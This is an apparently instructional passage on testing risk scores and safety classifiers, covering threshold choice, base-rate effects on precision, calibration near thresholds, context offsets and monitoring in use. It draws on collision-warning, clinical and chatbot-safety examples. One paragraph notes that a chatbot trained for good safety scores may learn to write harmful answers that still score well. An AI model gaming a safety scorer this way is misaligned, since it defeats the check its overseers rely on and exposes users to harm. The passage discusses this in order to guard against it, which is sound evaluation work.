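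Two measures of order can also give different results. Training on severity pairs hardly changed the area under the precision–recall curve but raised the share of severity pairs ordered correctly from 58.3% to 76.2%. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so this improvement may be smaller on violations ranked by people.

On BeaverTails, severity pairs lowered the calibration error by 0.007 and the extra rules lowered it by a further 0.032, although Jiang and colleagues credit the severity pairs with most of the improvement in calibration. On another dataset, WildGuardMix, the extra rules raised the error from 0.033 to 0.047. A good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another, so a developer should measure calibration on data that resemble the intended use.

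### The tests in order

#### Choose the threshold on separate data

This check detects a threshold that fits the test cases too closely. If a developer sets the alarm threshold at the lowest score among 20 dangerous scenes, the alarm catches all 20 and the measured miss rate is zero. But by the conformal formula, the expected miss rate on new dangerous scenes is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

The developer needs one set of cases for training, a second for choosing the threshold and fitting any recalibration curve, and a third for testing. All frames from one drive, or all answers to one prompt, belong in the same set.

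#### Count errors at the expected accident rate

This reveals when an alarm that looks reliable in a test would nearly always be false in use. The collision-warning data contained 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences. The table shows the results for an alarm that detects 90% of dangerous sequences and sounds in 3% of safe ones, first on those data and then on 100,000 sequences of which one in 1,000 is dangerous.

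| | Test data | One in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sequences | 180 | 100 |
| Safe sequences | 129 | 99,900 |
| Correct alarms | 162 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 4 | 2,997 |
| Precision | 98% | 3% |

If $\pi$ is the share of dangerous sequences, $R$ the share of them that the alarm catches and $F$ the false alarm rate in safe sequences, then the share of alarms that are correct is

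$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The model and its ordering are identical in both columns, and so is the ROC area. Only $\pi$ has changed.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the lower accident rate, $F$ would have to fall from 3% to 0.09%. The 129 safe sequences are too few to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms in any of them, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming 0.09% would take about 3,300 safe sequences with no false alarms.

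Probabilities need the same correction. If the dangerous and safe sequences on the road look like those in the test data, a 99% prediction that is well calibrated on the test data corresponds to a risk of about 6.6% on the road.

#### Check calibration near the threshold

This catches probabilities that are right on average but wrong near the threshold at which the system acts. Suppose a model predicts a 1% risk of collision for 1,000 scenes and a 10% risk for another 1,000. If 30 of the first group and 80 of the second end in a collision, the model has predicted the total of 110 exactly. But a system that warns only above a 2% risk gives no warning in the first group, where the true risk is 3%.

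Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of calibration. The weakest compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. The next adds the calibration slope, which is below 1 when predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones. For a stronger check, the developer plots a curve of the observed event rate against the predicted risk and reads off the error around the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for this curve. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a random sample needs about 20,000 cases to include 200 dangerous ones.

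The size of the error matters more than whether a statistical test detects it. The hard-drive model failed its calibration test with a p-value of about $10^{-136}$, yet the average deviation was only 1.8 percentage points. With almost 18,000 drives, even a small error produces a very low p-value.

#### Include sets where every option is unacceptable

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure whether the best available answer is good enough to send. If all four answers to a question about poison are harmful, a model that ranks them perfectly scores 100%, but a chatbot that always sends the top answer still sends a harmful one. The developer should therefore test the complete system on prompts for which reviewers reject every answer, and count how often it sends one. The system should generate as many answers per prompt in the test as it will in use, because each extra answer is another chance for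 the model to overrate a bad one.

The equivalent test for a car uses a scene in which every manoeuvre ends in a collision. It checks whether the car detects the emergency and brakes, or treats the top-ranked manoeuvre as safe and continues at full speed.

Sets where every option is acceptable reveal the opposite fault. If a system rejects all the acceptable answers to a harmless question, its threshold is too strict for that kind of question, even if it ranked the answers correctly.

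#### Compare thresholds across contexts

The developer can check for context offsets, where the same score corresponds to different risks in different contexts, by finding the score at which the risk reaches the chosen level separately for each kind of road, prompt or patient. If those scores differ widely, a single threshold will be too strict in some contexts and too lax in others.

*Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* tested QRISK2 and a Framingham score in a British study of three ethnic groups. Both had an ROC area of 0.72 in men, and they also discriminated about equally well in women. But QRISK2 predicted only 73% of the observed risk in European women and 52% in South Asian women. If these ratios hold at every level of risk, a 20% treatment threshold selects European women only once their true risk reaches about 27%, and South Asian women only at about 38%.

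An overall average can hide such differences. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a test on 1.1 million women in which QRISK2 predicted 1.01 times as many events as occurred and a Framingham score predicted 1.03 times as many. Despite this close overall agreement, the paper recommends checking age groups and other subgroups separately. Small groups may have too few events for a firm conclusion, as the African Caribbean participants did in the study of three ethnic groups. The developer then has to collect more cases or use a more cautious threshold for that group.

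#### Repeat after a change of population or model

This catches a threshold that was right for conditions that no longer hold. Developers can't always guess which way the error will go. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease from a population in which 31% of patients had the disease. When other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% had it, the model overestimated the risk, although one might expect it to underestimate risk where the disease is more common. Its predictions were also too extreme.

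The definition of the event can change too. In *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, the SCORE2 model slightly overestimated men's risk under two definitions of cardiovascular disease and underestimated it under a third. A collision-warning score could have the same problem if one data set counts near-crashes as events and another counts only crashes.

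The score also needs new tests when the model being scored changes. If a developer trains a chatbot to get good safety scores, the chatbot may learn to write harmful answers that still get good scores. The old test set contains few such answers, so the developer has to collect new answers from the trained chatbot. Jiang and colleagues used their safety model to train chatbots but did not specifically study whether the chatbots exploited its errors.

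### What to monitor in use

The number of alarms is the easiest thing to monitor, but it can change little even when dangerous sequences become much more common. In the example with 100,000 sequences, the system gives 3,087 alarms. If dangerous sequences become ten times as common, it gives 3,870, only a quarter more, because most alarms are false in either case. The share of correct alarms rises much more, from 3% to 23%. The developer should therefore have people review a random sample of alarms every week and track the share that are correct.

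Misses are harder to find. The same system does not flag 96,913 sequences, of which only 10 are dangerous, so reviewers who check 1,000 unflagged sequences at random will usually find none. They will find more if they concentrate on scores just below the threshold. The sample should still include a few randomly chosen low scores, to reveal dangerous cases that the model badly underrates. To estimate the overall miss rate, the developer then has to weight each reviewed case to account for how likely it was to be sampled. Accident reports and user complaints can reveal further misses.

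A successful warning can be miscounted as a false alarm, because if the driver brakes in response and avoids a crash, the record shows an alarm without a collision. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether a collision was likely when the alarm sounded. Another option is to compute the score on some drives without warning the driver and compare it with what happens, but this is only acceptable where withholding the warning puts nobody at extra risk, for example while another warning system is active.

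It also helps to record the distribution of scores in each context. If all the night-driving scores rise by the same amount after a camera update, but reviewers rate the danger the same as before, the offset has changed and the developer can correct for it by moving the threshold for night scenes. If reviewers find dangerous scenes scoring below safe ones more often than before, the ordering has got worse. Moving the threshold can't fix that, so the model needs retraining.
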